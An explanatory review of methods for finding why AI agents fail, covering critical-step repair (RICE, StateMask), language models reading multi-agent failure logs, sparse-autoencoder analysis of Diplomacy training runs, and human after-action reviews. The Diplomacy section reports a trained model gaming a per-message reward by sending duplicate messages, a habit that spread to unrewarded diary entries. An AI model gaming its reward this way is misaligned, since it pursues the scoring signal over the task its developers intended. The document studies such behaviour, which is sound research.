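The repair in *StateMask* restarts the agent only at critical steps. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *RICE* that this can cause overfitting, where the agent gets better at those situations and worse at the rest of the task. *RICE* therefore starts the agent from a mix of critical steps and ordinary starting positions. Critical steps usually make up a quarter to a half of the mix. The agent also gets extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

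They tested this on four simulated robots and four applied tasks outside games. To find out whether the choice of steps mattered, they also ran the same repair from randomly chosen steps. Four of the eight tasks show the pattern (higher numbers are better):

| Task | Before repair | Critical steps only | Mixed, random steps | Mixed, critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
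| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3,769 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

Restarting only at critical steps made the network-defence and driving agents worse than before, whereas *RICE* improved all eight agents. But on the four robots, replacing the chosen steps with random ones still gave 86 to 94 percent of the gain, so most of the improvement there came from the extra training and exploration. On the applied tasks, random steps gave at most 42 percent of the gain, and in network defence they made the agent worse, which is much better evidence that the chosen steps were useful.

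*RICE* also simplifies the mask in a way that can hide errors. It trains the mask to maximise the agent's return plus the bonus, assuming that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own. Suppose an agent always turns left at a fork, into a pit. A random action would sometimes avoid the pit, so the assumption fails at the step an analyst is looking for. The original mask would keep the agent's action at the fork, because randomising it changes the return. The simplified mask would randomise the action to increase the return, and so rate the fatal turn as unimportant.

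An experiment in *StateMask* supports this concern. A mask that maximised return explained poorly trained agents less faithfully than the original mask did, but the two masks had similar fidelity for the agents in *RICE*. Cheng and colleagues also suggest filtering out critical steps where the agent already takes the best action, for example by checking where the value estimate still has large errors.

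### Language models as readers of failure logs

When a team of language-model agents fails, another language model can read the team's written log and identify the step that went wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works on Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 such teams. The teams were answering research questions using the web and files, not playing games.

Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, deciding which agent was responsible and at which step. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their first judgments and settled these by discussion. GPT-4o then tried to identify the responsible agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging one step after another until it found an error, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The table averages the results with and without the correct answer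 to the team's task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step, logs of up to 10 steps | Right step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| One step after another | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Averaged over both kinds of log, the best method found the right step 14.2 percent of the time. It barely beat guessing on the short logs, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. The method of reading the whole log is better for finding the general area, since 43 percent of the answers it produced for the longer logs were within five steps of the right step.

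Combining two methods helped a little. When GPT-4o first chose the agent from the whole log and then examined only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3 percent of the longer logs, but this cost almost nine times as much as a single reading. Knowing the correct answer to the task always helped it identify the agent, but helped it find the step in only three of six comparisons. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, reached 13.8 percent.

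These figures date from May 2025 and should not be taken as the limit for current models, which are far more capable. The labels also have a weakness that a better model would not fix. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by what happens when someone corrects it, but their experts chose it by reading the logs, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with expert opinion. If a game can restart from any step, an analyst could check the step a model names by correcting it and replaying from there. The model would then only need to suggest a few good candidates.

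The three methods were often wrong about single logs but more reliable in aggregate. All three correctly identified which member of one team caused the most failures.

### Unintended behaviour across a training run

An analyst may also need to search thousands of plays to find when a bad habit arose during training. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did such a search on 6,400 plays of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. The plays came from two training runs of a large language model, which improved in only one of them.

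Part of their search used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, from which it can reconstruct x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, D, b and c are learned. Training minimises the reconstruction error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the features. Because of the penalty, the network learns to describe each input with a few active features, and a single feature often corresponds to something a person can name.

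Yan and colleagues had Gemma 3, a different language model from the one they had trained, read the transcripts, and used the autoencoder to extract features from Gemma 3's activations. The features therefore label the text and cannot show how the trained model made its choices. The researchers looked for features that became more or less common during training, then had a language model describe them and group similar ones. Separately, language models summarised the plays in stages and proposed changes in behaviour from the summaries.

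The features showed that the model increasingly sent duplicate messages. It did so because the reward included 0.02 for each message sent in certain phases of the game. But the model also began to write duplicate diary entries, which were not rewarded. Simple text searches confirmed both trends. The researchers think the rewarded habit had spread to a similar action. This is plausible, but they did not retrain the model without the message reward to see whether both habits would disappear.

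In the unsuccessful run, the model failed to learn the command that ends a phase. A feature for this command began to differ between the two runs at the sixth batch of training, three batches before the reward did. This is a promising warning sign, but it has not been tested beyond one successful and one unsuccessful run. Counting how often the model used the command might have worked just as well.

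### Whether the findings helped anyone

Yan and colleagues then had three developers of the game environment rate how useful the findings were. The developers called 90 percent of the findings from summaries helpful, compared with 85 percent of those from groups of features and 63 percent of those from single features.

A practical test reversed this order. Thirty-two people read pairs of short excerpts and judged which came from later in training, with or without one of the findings as a hint. Seven of the 12 hints from groups of features improved their accuracy, but only one of the six from summaries did. A hint about imperial role-play raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, while one about foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because some excerpts contained no foreign language. The 277 answers were spread over 18 hints, about 15 each, so the figures for individual hints are very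 uncertain. The excerpts were also only 250 tokens long, too short to show the long-term strategies that the summaries tended to describe.

In another test, the researchers added ten findings to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a clearly significant result (t = 2.91). However, if the spreads they give are standard deviations, t would be about 2.1 with the stated ten games per condition, which is borderline. The reported value would fit 20 games per condition.

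### Inside models trained on a board game

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined the internals of three small language models that had learned Tic-Tac-Toe by reinforcement learning. The game is small enough for a program to list every position and its best moves, so an analyst can identify every losing move exactly and concentrate on why the model made it.

They passed the models' activations through sparse autoencoders, drew the results as a flat map, and measured how cleanly the map's main axis separated different kinds of position. For a middle layer of the best model, the separation changed as follows (higher means cleaner):

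| Property of the position | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| Which positions are mirror images or rotations | 26 | 12 |

Nagar and Tan conclude that training mainly taught the model to make better use of information already explicit in its instructions. Strategic ideas such as forks, where a player threatens to win in two places at once, remained weakly represented. However, a low number in the table means only that a property does not dominate the map, and the model could still store it less prominently.

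The model's behaviour is better evidence that it had not learned the game's geometry. For boards it had trained on, it gave matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions only 56.7 percent of the time, about the same as for new boards. Its accuracy also fell from 73 to 44 percent when it received the board as a drawing made of characters instead of a description in words. A player that had learned the geometry should have done better on both tests.

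The models' activations perfectly distinguished impossible boards from legal ones, yet the models played the same way on both. A missed fork might likewise be represented in the activations without affecting the move, so a bad move may not mean that the model lacked the information.

Such methods become harder to use when an agent acts over many steps. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent that tried to use buttons and fields that did not exist. They could often predict the error from the agent's activations before the agent wrote anything. Pushing the activations in one direction corrected 85 percent of the errors but spoiled 7 percent of valid actions. The correction worked much less well after a small change to how the prompt listed the available actions. When they changed one action in a run to compare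 it with the original, the two runs soon diverged so far that comparing their later activations meant little.

### Human reviewers

People can also search replays, and several studies have tested what helps them. Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a robot taking penalty kicks, with the critical steps highlighted by four methods. For a nearly optimal agent, 71 percent thought *StateMask* best matched their intuition, and for a weaker one 59 percent did. These results measure preference, and the Diplomacy study suggests that people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

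Counting the faults that people find is a better test. Armed forces use after-action reviews to work out what happened in a mission and why. The AAR/AI procedure adapts these reviews for judging AI agents. In early studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants reported that it helped them organise their thoughts, and some used it to show that an agent's predictions were wrong.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, then studied how well people who knew the domain found an agent's faults. According to the summary in *How Far Are We?* (2023), those who followed the procedure found significantly more faults and did so more precisely. AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) adds that they were also more consistent. The higher precision matters because people can also find more faults simply by labeling more things as faults.

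Khanna and colleagues suspect that part of the benefit came from labelling, which may have encouraged participants to think about a general kind of fault instead of single instances. A study could test this by giving two groups the same procedure and asking only one to write labels. If labelling helps, that group should be better at predicting the agent's mistakes in games it has not watched.

Newer tools combine human review with automation. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a replay viewer that marks the agent's decision points on the timeline and lets the reviewer ask a language model about the moment on screen. This spares the reviewer much of the searching, but the model's answers can be wrong.

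*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) measured that risk in people looking for defects in video games. When the AI helper misjudged a case, people using it were right only 20.3 percent of the time, compared with 32.2 percent for people without it. People given both the helper and background knowledge were right 27.4 percent of the time. A wrongly marked step may mislead a reviewer of a lost game in the same way. The reviewer could guard against this by writing down a candidate step before looking at the machine's choice, then replaying the game from both steps.
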